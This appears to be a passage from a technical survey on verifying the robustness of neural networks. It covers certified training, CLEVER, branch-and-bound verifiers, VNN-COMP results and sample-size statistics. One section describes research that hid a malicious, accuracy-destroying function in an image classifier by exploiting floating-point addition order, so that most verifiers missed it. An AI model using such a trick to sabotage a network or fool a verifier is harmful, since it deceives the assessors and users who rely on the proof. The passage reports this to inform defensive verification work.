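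Semidefinite programs also capture interactions within a layer. They express each ReLU as quadratic constraints and relax the resulting problem to a convex one, which takes far more computation than propagating linear bounds. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can still give a tighter bound when a layer has a single neuron. They also note that it was unclear how to extend the semidefinite method beyond ReLU.

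*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that no fixed convex relaxation with finite resources is precise enough for every ReLU network, even if it uses multi-neuron constraints. For any such relaxation and any chosen error, some network has a bound that is wrong by more than that error. A verifier that has to settle every input must therefore combine its relaxation with another method, such as splitting the problem into cases.

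### Training networks for loose bounds

The looseness of a bound depends on how a network computes its function. The running example with c = 0.6 has exactly the same margin as

m = 0.1 + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

Interval bounds are now [0, 1] for the inner ReLU, [−0.5, 0.5] for the difference, [0, 0.5] for the outer ReLU and [0.1, 0.6] for the margin, which is the true range. The fastest method now proves that the network is robust, which it previously left undecided, although the margin for every input is unchanged.

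Certified training looks for weights with this property. During training, the software computes lower bounds on the margins and calculates the loss from those bounds instead of from the network's actual scores. The resulting loss L_bound is at least as large as the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation set, so reducing it pushes the network towards provable robustness. The original version of IBP training minimises

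v · L_clean + (1 − v) · L_bound

where L_clean is the ordinary loss. The weight v falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows from zero to its final value, because training is unstable if it starts with the full perturbation set.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares this method with three successors. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the intermediate layers and linear bounds for the output. SABR propagates only a small box, centred on a point that PGD finds within the perturbation set. This box does not cover the whole set, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness, and a sound verifier must check the finished network. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of L_bound and the loss on an adversarial example.

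Kaulen and colleagues searched for good settings for each method and verified the results with a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows one of their CIFAR-10 networks for each method and ℓ∞ limit. Accuracy is measured on unaltered images.

| Method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
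| IBP | 71.40% | 55.54% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

The most accurate networks in the table lose about 13 points of ordinary accuracy at 2/255 and 40 points at 8/255, compared with the ordinary network on the RobustBench list. Some of this loss comes from the architecture, since the certified networks all use the same seven-layer design. By comparison, RobustBench's leading network, which uses adversarial training, loses only about one point, although its robustness is unproven and it was trained on far more images.

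How much precision is lost depends strongly on the task. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, an IBP network reached 98.52% accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, an MTL-IBP network reached only 39.75% and 30.67%, even with a limit of 1/255. Progress at the larger CIFAR-10 limit has nearly stopped, since the oldest method in the table has the highest certified accuracy there.

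Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, a usual practice in the field that they themselves criticise. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255.

The newer methods also depend more on slow verification. The same team retrained networks with previously published settings and bounded them with CROWN alone. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

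| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved by CROWN | Withstands the attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29 points |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77 points |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67 points |

Using a complete verifier, SABR's developers reported a certified accuracy of 62.84% for their own network with these settings. The SABR network is therefore probably robust on most of the images that CROWN left undecided, but CROWN's bounds are too loose to prove it. SABR and MTL-IBP gain ordinary accuracy partly by fitting the network less closely to loose bounds. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should return to producing networks that take little compute to verify. Their argument is persuasive for an assessor who must repeat the proof after every software update.

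### CLEVER, an estimate without a proof

Another way to bound the safe distance is to ask how fast the margin can change. Suppose that, within a distance R of x, the margin never changes by more than L per unit of distance. L is then a local Lipschitz constant, and no error can occur closer than

min( m(x)/L, R )

In the running example, L = 1 and R = 1. With c = 0.45, the formula gives 0.45, which is exactly where the margin reaches zero. With c = 0.6, it gives 0.6, which is safe but pessimistic.

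For this to be a proof, L must be at least as large as the true constant, but it is hard to compute such a value for a large network without greatly overestimating the constant. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed estimating L instead. To compute their score, CLEVER, a program takes batches of gradients at random points around the input and keeps the largest gradient size from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library that includes CLEVER. The distribution's finite upper end serves as the estimate of L.

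CLEVER works on ImageNet networks that were far too large for exact verification, but it is fast only compared with a proof. In one ImageNet experiment, it used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or 204,800 gradients, for each pair of image and rival class. That is about a hundred times as many gradients as AutoAttack computes for an image that withstands its attacks.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input to one of 255 steps per unit before passing it to a fragile network. The rounding masks the gradient, so the estimate of L from the sampled points is 0 and the score rises to its maximum, R. In the running example with c = 0.45, this would give a safe distance of 1, although the network still fails at about 0.45.

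CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which the theory permits, and made them so narrow that random points almost never land on one. He also warned that computer rounding can make gradients vanish in an ordinary network without alerting the user. An inflated CLEVER score looks like any other good score, whereas a loose interval bound at least shows the user that the input is undecided.

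In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the developers said they intended the score for engineers who know how their own network works. Such an engineer can run the rounding step normally but treat it as if it left the input unchanged when computing gradients. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images, and the masking steps no longer raised the score. For the second most likely class, it averaged 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser colour values and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

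This answers the staircase example if the engineer knows about the staircase, but it does not answer the general objection. The developers reply that CLEVER avoids saturation because it uses the scores before the final softmax, but Goodfellow's warning also covered sigmoid units inside the network, which can still saturate. The developers also note that their average scores are below the distances at which a strong attack succeeded, for example 0.142 against 0.206. A true lower bound would be below those distances, but an overestimate of the distance to the nearest error could be too, because the nearest error may be closer than the one the attack found.

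## Why is an exact proof so expensive?

For the running example with c = 0.6, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15, although the true minimum is 0.1. A complete verifier then divides the perturbation set into smaller regions, where the bounds are tighter, and continues until it has proved every region safe or found an error. The amount of computation an exact proof needs depends mainly on how many regions the verifier has to check.

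### Branch and bound

Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unchecked regions, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set, and handles each region as follows:

1. It computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the region is safe and leaves the list.
2. If the bound is not positive, the verifier looks for an input in the region with a margin of zero or less. If it finds one, the network is not robust and the search ends.
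3. If it finds none, it splits the region in two and puts both parts on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the network is worst-case robust at that input.

For large ReLU networks, verifiers usually split on an unstable neuron. If t is the value that enters its ReLU, one part contains the inputs with t ≤ 0 and the other those with t ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each part, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it.

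The first neuron in the running example receives x itself, so the split is at x = 0. To the left, both ReLUs return 0 and the margin is 0.6. To the right, the first ReLU returns exactly x, and relaxing only the second gives

m ≥ 0.6 − x + max(0, x − 0.5)

The lowest value of the right-hand side is 0.1. Both minima are positive, so the proof is complete after checking two regions. With c = 0.45, the minima are 0.45 and −0.05. The negative minimum occurs at x = 0.5, so the search ends with that point as a counterexample.

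With looser bounds, a verifier has to split the input into more regions. Suppose it uses only intervals and cuts at x = 0.5. The left part has a bound of 0.1, but a piece of width w in the right part has a bound of 0.1 − w. Each piece must be narrower than 0.1 for its bound to be positive, so covering the right part takes at least six pieces. Developers have to balance the time spent on each bound against the number of regions.

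The verifier α,β-CROWN, which has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021, computes linear bounds for many regions at once on a graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how it avoids solving a linear program for each region. When a split requires t ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·t from the function it is minimising, where β is zero or positive. This cannot raise the function at any input that satisfies t ≥ 0, so a lower bound on the new function also holds for the original at those inputs. The verifier then adjusts β and the slopes of the relaxation to make the bound as high as possible.

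### Why the number of cases can double with each neuron

Each of the s unstable neurons can be on or off, which gives 2^s combinations. Fixing all the states makes the network linear, and a linear program then finds the exact minimum for that combination. The running example has two unstable neurons and four combinations, one of which is impossible because x cannot be below 0 and above 0.5 at once. The verifier needed only two regions because it never had to split on the second neuron.

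In the worst case, 30 undecided neurons can mean checking about a billion regions. With 60, there are about 10^18 regions, which would take over 36,000 years to check at a million per second. Good bounds usually settle most regions long before every neuron has a fixed state, so real run times are often far below the worst case. But when a problem comes close to it, more hardware barely helps, because doubling the number of processors allows for only one more undecided neuron in the same time.

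Splitting the input ranges instead works well for small control networks. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image gives 2^3072 pieces.

### What NP-completeness means here

In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an early exact verifier, and proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause.

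The translation uses one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One way to represent the clause above is

1 − ReLU(C − A − B)

This equals 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 for every other combination of truth values. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause equal 1 and every extra term equal 0. A verifier that could quickly decide whether such an input exists for any of these networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

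No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in a time that grows only polynomially with its length, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This applies to the hardest cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks, with up to 100 variables each. Three of the seven tools solved all 100, and the other four solved between 10 and 59. NP-completeness explains why no verifier can guarantee a short run time for every network, but it doesn't predict how long a particular network will take.

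Proofs are also much harder to check than counterexamples. A proof of robustness may rest on millions of regions, and the assessor usually has to trust the software that processed them. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Reluplex's best-known test was on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that choose turn advisories to keep aircraft from colliding. Each network has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, six layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs. The test checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 problems in total. Most of these problems cover wide ranges of flight conditions, unlike the small changes around one image discussed so far.

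The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. This progress came partly from newer algorithms and partly from newer hardware. The early problems were also small, since each network has only about 13,000 parameters.

### The 2025 competition

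VNN-COMP 2025 had 25 benchmarks, each with the usual six-hour limit. Sixteen were in the regular track, and the nine with less support among the participants were in an extended track. Teams set their tools' parameters before the organisers released the final test problems, and each team chose one of three cloud machines that cost the same. Four tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor, and three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

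A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and any other outcome earned nothing. The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which made 1,600 the highest possible total for the regular track.

| Tool | Main method | Score | Solved, of 2,699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
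| NeuralSAT | Branching that records impossible combinations of neuron states | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, with splits on inputs or neurons | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, with splits on inputs and neurons | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | Search for counterexamples, then star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | Star sets at several levels of precision | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and local search, without sound proofs | 593.3 | 1,439 |

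Zonotopes and star sets are regions with more flexible shapes than boxes, so they preserve some of the links between neurons that intervals lose.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 95% of the 2,699 regular problems, but its success rate varied widely between benchmarks. It solved all 1,080 problems involving sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The 124 problems it left unsolved all come from four image benchmarks. The table shows the share solved on some small and large benchmarks, including two from the extended track.

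| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 4,000 | 100% | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
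| Vision transformers (extended) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet (extended) | 138 million | 150,000 | 100% | no entry | 77.8% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided.

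The results for CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the transformers understate what the tools can do on ordinary test images, because the benchmarks' designers removed inputs that a fast linear bound could already prove robust. They also allowed only 100 seconds per input. But the team behind α,β-CROWN designed all three benchmarks, which may have helped that tool.

### Wrong proofs

A complete verifier is worth running only if its answers are correct. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests this with 50 problems, each with a counterexample that is hard for gradient attacks to find, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. The results list 12 proofs for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA, although α,β-CROWN reported a counterexample for all 50 problems.

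A similar conflict arose on CIFAR-100. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, more than any other tool, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 problems had both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample. NNV kept the top score of 100 when the organisers required counterexamples to hold exactly in their own software environment. Its score dropped to 0 when they allowed a tolerance of 10^(−6) for rounding, because they then counted 19 of its proofs as wrong. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

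Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples caused an error on one computer but not on another. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that followed in 2026, under which a counterexample that holds only within a tolerance earns full points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. This is fair for scoring a contest, but an assessor deciding on deployment should treat such a case as a failure, because the network may make the error on the car's computer.

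### The 2026 competition

The July 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, with time limits totalling 147.5 hours per tool. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Two developers built vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. That it came second suggests that writing a competitive verifier now takes much less expert labour, although someone still has to establish that the program is sound.

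SuperSimple, another new entrant, does not use branching. It runs a PGD attack, then computes linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the problem. It still finished ninth, ahead of four tools with more elaborate methods. Its developer intended it partly as a measure of what non-experts can achieve with modest hardware.

Ladner and colleagues also report that α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images (about 5%) across six networks with certified training. The rate varied widely, and was only 1.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The table compares two networks at 2/255, and its last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

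| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider seven-layer | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but with more time the verifier might show that it is the more robust of the two. The 1,433 runs that timed out on this network took nearly 17 days of computation in total without producing a result. A certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the time limit and the share of timeouts.

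### Attempts to reduce the cost

*E-Globe*, by Li and colleagues, reduces the work by accepting a small imprecision. It stops once its lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin differ by at most a chosen amount. It can stop earlier if the lower bound becomes positive, which proves that the network is robust, or if the upper bound becomes negative, which shows that the network makes an error.

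The lower bound comes from β-CROWN. For the upper bound, E-Globe describes each unstable ReLU exactly, with two variables p and q:

t = p − q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·q = 0

Since p or q must be zero, p equals ReLU(t). Any solution therefore corresponds to a real input, and its margin cannot be below the true minimum. In the running example with c = 0.6, the lower bound before any split is −0.15, and the upper bound is 0.1 if the solver finds the minimum. The split at x = 0 raises the lower bound to 0.1, making the two bounds equal.

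The solver can still stop at a local minimum, as a gradient attack can, and the verifier then needs further splits. E-Globe reduces the computation for these splits by starting each new problem from the previous solution. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its upper bounds were much tighter than those from PGD. The time to compute them grew polynomially, while run time grew exponentially for mixed-integer programming, an exact method with an on/off variable for each unstable neuron. However, a network whose smallest margin is very close to zero can remain undecided, so Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as incomplete.

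A verifier can also run out of memory before it reaches its time limit. One layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights alone, and the verifier must store its own coefficients as well. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing this data between two graphics processors.

The first method divides both the weights and the coefficients across processors. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But to avoid constant communication, it replaces some linear bounds with intervals. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the replacement made almost no difference with two layers, but it shifted the bounds by about 2.5 to 6 with four layers and by about 750 to 790 with six. The bounds remained sound, but an error as large as the one with six layers makes them useless for proving robustness.

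The second method stores half the weights on each processor and reassembles each layer when needed. It reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left every bound identical to the last bit. With it, the verifier completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network from VNN-COMP. The method is useful for networks that barely exceed one processor's memory. However, during branch and bound, most of the memory goes to the slopes stored for each neuron, which this method does not divide. Neither method reduces the number of regions.

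### The distance to a car or a scanner

The competition's driving benchmarks show how much designers have to simplify. For an object detector based on YOLOv2, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 input values. A colour image from a one-megapixel camera has about three million values, some 370 times as many. α,β-CROWN solved 85% of the problems in this benchmark. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. α,β-CROWN solved 43 of its 45 problems, but in every case by finding a counterexample rather than proving robustness.

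None of the 2025 benchmarks uses medical images. A typical CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels has about 262,000 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image, and a scan consists of many slices.

Small perturbation sets can also make the results look better than they are. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, covers camera movement, a realistic source of error. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems. But the permitted movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than those of a camera on a moving robot.

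The VGG-16 results show that a verifier can handle a network of realistic size when few neurons are undecided. Verifying a large network against a perturbation set wide enough to cover real camera movement or sensor noise is much harder, and the competition offers little evidence that any tool can do it.

### Why a proof can fail on the deployed system

Even a correct proof usually applies to an idealised network with exact arithmetic. In the deployed network, rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, the next number after 2^24 is 2^24 + 2. Adding 1 to 2^24 therefore gives 2^24 again, and

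2^24 + 1 − 2^24

comes out as 0 if the computer works from left to right. If it subtracts first, or uses double precision, the result is 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how this effect can hide a malicious function from a verifier. The researchers took an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. They added a neuron whose output depends on the precision or the order of addition, and connected it so that certain outputs make the network misclassify its inputs. The network's accuracy is normally 98.11%, but falls to 0.11% when the hidden function is active.

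The hardest version to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number ω, and then subtracts ω. In that order, the result is 512. If ω is added first, rounding removes every 1 and the result is 0, which activates the hidden function.

The team built five such networks, two that react to precision and three that react to the order of addition. They ran the order-based networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed together). One network was 0.11% accurate on a graphics processor with one image at a time and 98.11% accurate on the same processor with ten. Another failed in only one environment. The version with 512 ones failed in none, although there is an order of addition that activates it.

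Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN, on the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-based networks, but six missed the second. All ten missed the third, which has 512 ones, as well as the network that reacts to precision. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still describe the idealised network.

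These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment does not show that ordinary networks often fail in this way. But the danger is real for an assessor who receives a network from an untrusted supplier, and the differences in results between machines at VNN-COMP 2025 arose without sabotage.

One remedy is to fix the precision, rounding rule and order of operations in the deployed system and have the verifier follow exactly the same steps. Interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network. But the proof covers only that configuration, so a new processor, library version or batch size may require a new proof. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which has a predictable rounding error.

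If the order of operations can vary, the verifier has to allow for all possible orders. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is computationally hard. The verifier can instead use a looser, standard limit on rounding error that holds for every order. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, this limit is approximately (n − 1) · 2^(−24) times the sum of their absolute values. For the neuron with 512 ones, it is about 1,026, so a verifier using it would consider both 0 and 512 possible. Adding such limits in every layer would lower the bounds and leave more inputs undecided, so the verifier would need more splits to complete the proof.

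## How many random samples does a guarantee need?

A sampling test avoids the splitting that makes exact proofs slow. The assessor draws n perturbations from a chosen distribution, runs the network once on each and counts the errors. The number of draws needed for a guarantee depends on the tolerance κ, the error level α and the distance between κ and the true failure rate p. The size of the network affects only the time per draw.

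### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that none of the n draws causes an error. If p were above κ, each draw would succeed with a probability below 1 − κ, and all n would succeed with a probability below (1 − κ)^n. The assessor can therefore certify the input, meaning conclude that p ≤ κ, if (1 − κ)^n is at most α. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − κ)

With κ = 1% and α = 5%, this is 299 draws. The table gives other cases, all for a single input.

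| Tolerance κ | α = 5% | α = 0.1% | α = 10^(−10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 | 449 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 2,292 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 23,015 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 230,247 |

High confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Lowering α from one in 20 to one in ten billion takes less than eight times as many, while making the tolerance κ ten times smaller always takes about ten times as many. For the 10,000 MNIST test images at α = 5%, the rule requires about three million forward passes with κ = 1% and 300 million with κ = 0.01%. Plain sampling is impractical for failure rates far below 0.01%.

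The error level α describes the procedure, not any single result. If an assessor used α = 5% on 10,000 inputs that all slightly exceeded the tolerance, about 500 would pass by luck. An assessor testing many inputs therefore has good reason to choose a much smaller α.

### When some draws fail

One failure in 299 draws breaks the zero-failure rule, but it doesn't show that p is above 1%. The exact binomial method, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, works for any count. If k of n draws fail, the upper bound on p is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability above α. The assessor certifies the input if this bound is at most κ. For κ = 1% and α = 5%, the requirement grows as follows:

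| Failures allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws needed | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 | 1,693 |

Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, because it gives a simple formula for the upper bound:

k/n + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

In the running example, the choice between the exact bound and Hoeffding's matters more when few draws fail. With c = 0.45, about 275 of 1,000 draws fail, and at α = 5% the exact upper bound is 29.9% and Hoeffding's is 31.4%. With c = 0.6, no draws fail, and the exact bound is 0.30%, but Hoeffding's is 3.9%, about 13 times as high. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have, which occurs at p = 50%, but the variance is much smaller when failures are rare.

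Hoeffding's bound requires ln(1/α)/(2κ²) draws to certify an input when no draw fails. At α = 5%, this is 14,979 draws for κ = 1%, compared with 299 for the exact method. For κ = 0.01%, it is about 150 million, compared with 29,956. Hoeffding's bound is a poor choice for robustness tests because they look for low failure rates.

Even the exact interval is slightly wider than necessary, because the number of failures must be a whole number. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with 100 draws and α = 0.1%. If the true success rate is above about 93%, the interval contains it every time instead of 99.9% of the time. Voráček removes this excess width by using a random number in the calculation, and proves that no other valid interval is tighter. But the result then depends partly on a number unrelated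 to the network, which an assessor might struggle to defend to a regulator.

### Failure rates close to the tolerance

An input with a failure probability of p = 0.5% meets a tolerance of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 draws without a failure, so the zero-failure test will usually reject it. The assessor needs about 2,600 draws for a 90% chance of certifying it at α = 5%, and about 81,000 if p = 0.9%.

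The random error in k/n shrinks only with the square root of n, so if the distance between p and κ is halved, it takes roughly four times as many draws to tell which is larger. If p equals κ, no practical number of draws will reliably settle whether p is within the limit. An assessor who fixes the number of draws in advance must either use many draws on every input or accept unclear results for inputs where p is close to κ.

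### Why stopping at a good result is invalid

Drawing until the result looks good, which is tempting because p is unknown, makes a wrong certification more likely. Suppose that p is just above 1%, so that certification would be wrong. The assessor makes 299 draws and certifies the input if there are no failures. Otherwise, the assessor continues to a total of 473 draws and allows one failure, and then to 628 and allows two. Each test has an error level of 5% by itself, but the chance that at least one of them certifies the input is 9.3%, and further extensions raise it towards 100%.

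Voráček notes that a planned 100,000 draws may be far more than necessary, since ten can be enough to see that an input will fail. They may also be too few, and the assessor cannot then run another test because the first has used up all of α.

A confidence sequence solves both problems. It gives an interval after every draw, and with probability 1 − α all of these intervals contain p. The assessor can therefore check the interval after any draw and stop once it lies entirely on one side of κ.

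One construction divides α among a series of planned looks. Voráček's version looks after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... draws and gives the k-th look α/(k(k + 1)). These shares (α/2, α/6, α/12, ...) add up to α. Doubling the sample each time keeps the number of looks small, so each gets a reasonable share. Another construction treats each draw as a bet against the claim that p is above κ, and certifies the input once the winnings are large enough.

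### PRoA

PRoA, the 2022 method from Zhang and colleagues for rotations, blur and other functional perturbations, also uses a confidence sequence. After n draws, it gives the estimated failure rate a margin of error of

t(n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log_1.1(n) + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8) / n )

where log_1.1 is the logarithm to base 1.1. This is a version of Hoeffding's inequality that remains valid however the assessor decides when to stop. PRoA certifies an input when the estimate plus t(n) is at most κ, and rejects it when the estimate minus t(n) is above κ. Otherwise it draws another batch, up to a maximum.

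In their main ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues used κ = 5% and α = 10^(−10). If no draws fail, PRoA can stop once t(n) falls to 0.05. This happens at about n = 6,913, where the numerator inside the square root is about 17.28 and √(17.28/6,913) ≈ 0.05. PRoA therefore needs about 6,900 draws to certify even an input with no failures, whereas the exact fixed test needs 449.

Early stopping accounts for little of this gap. A fixed Hoeffding test with the same κ and α needs 4,606 draws, so using Hoeffding instead of the exact binomial multiplies the number of draws by about ten. The adaptive bound multiplies it by only another 1.5. The gap widens for stricter tolerances. At κ = 1%, PRoA needs about 175,000 draws, compared with 2,292 for the exact test.

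Valid early stopping can require very few extra draws. Suppose that the assessor uses exact binomial tests and Voráček's shares, looks for the first time after 463 draws, and looks again each time the sample has doubled. The first look has an error level of α/2, for which 463 draws without a failure are enough. For an input that never fails, the option to continue after a bad first look therefore adds only 14 draws.

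Betting can also tolerate a few failures without many extra draws. The assessor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each correct prediction and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and certifies the input if the stake ever reaches 10^10. If p is 5% or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 10^10 is at most 10^(−10). An input with no failures takes 559 draws, and each failure adds about 40. An input with p = 1% takes about 930 draws on average, while PRoA would need about 10,800. The assessor can also run a second bet in the opposite direction, with its own error level, to reject inputs early.

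### PRoA's stand-in for errors

PRoA is also imprecise in a way that more draws cannot correct, because it counts large changes in the network's output probabilities rather than wrong predictions. Let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the original image. If every probability changes by less than d, the predicted class must stay the same. PRoA counts every other draw as a failure, even if the predicted class does not change.

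This condition is too strict. Certified inputs are robust within the stated error level, but some rejected inputs may be robust as well. Suppose a network gives the original image probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that d = 0.15. If a small rotation changes these to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the predicted class stays the same, but PRoA records a failure because the first probability rose by 0.38. Counting actual errors would avoid this without extra computation, since the forward pass already gives the predicted class.

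### PRoA on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks on 500 images each. The table gives averages per image for a convolutional network with about 26 million parameters and a vision transformer with 87 million. Rotations range up to 30 degrees in either direction, and brightness and contrast change by up to 30%.

| Network | Perturbation | Draws | Seconds | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
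| ResNetV2-50 | Rotation | 5,820 | 15.76 | 54% |
| ResNetV2-50 | Brightness and contrast | 7,930 | 20.51 | 40% |
| ResNetV2-50 | Blur | 2,420 | 6.66 | 17% |
| Vision transformer | Rotation | 7,260 | 49.62 | 41% |
| Vision transformer | Brightness and contrast | 9,950 | 70.69 | 34% |
| Vision transformer | Blur | 5,020 | 35.96 | 30% |

Blur takes the fewest draws because it causes many clear failures. If every draw fails, PRoA can reject the input after 19, though it may draw more because it samples in batches. The transformer averages 9,950 draws, more than the 6,913 needed for an image with no failures, because images with a few failures need more. At the same speed of about 7 milliseconds per draw, an exact test of an image with no failures would take roughly 3 seconds.

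PRoA's adaptive sampling still helped. For the transformer under changes in brightness and contrast, PRoA certified 34% of images, compared with 32% for an approximate confidence interval (Agresti–Coull), which took 36.83 seconds per image, and 24% for an earlier sampling method called SRC, which took 34.19 seconds. In most of the other tests, PRoA also certified at least as many images as both methods, because it can take more samples for difficult images. With a better bound, it could probably have kept this advantage in much less time.

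Exact verification against such wide perturbation sets is not practical at the scale of these experiments. But with κ = 5%, the network may still err on one in 20 random perturbations of a certified image.

### Randomised smoothing

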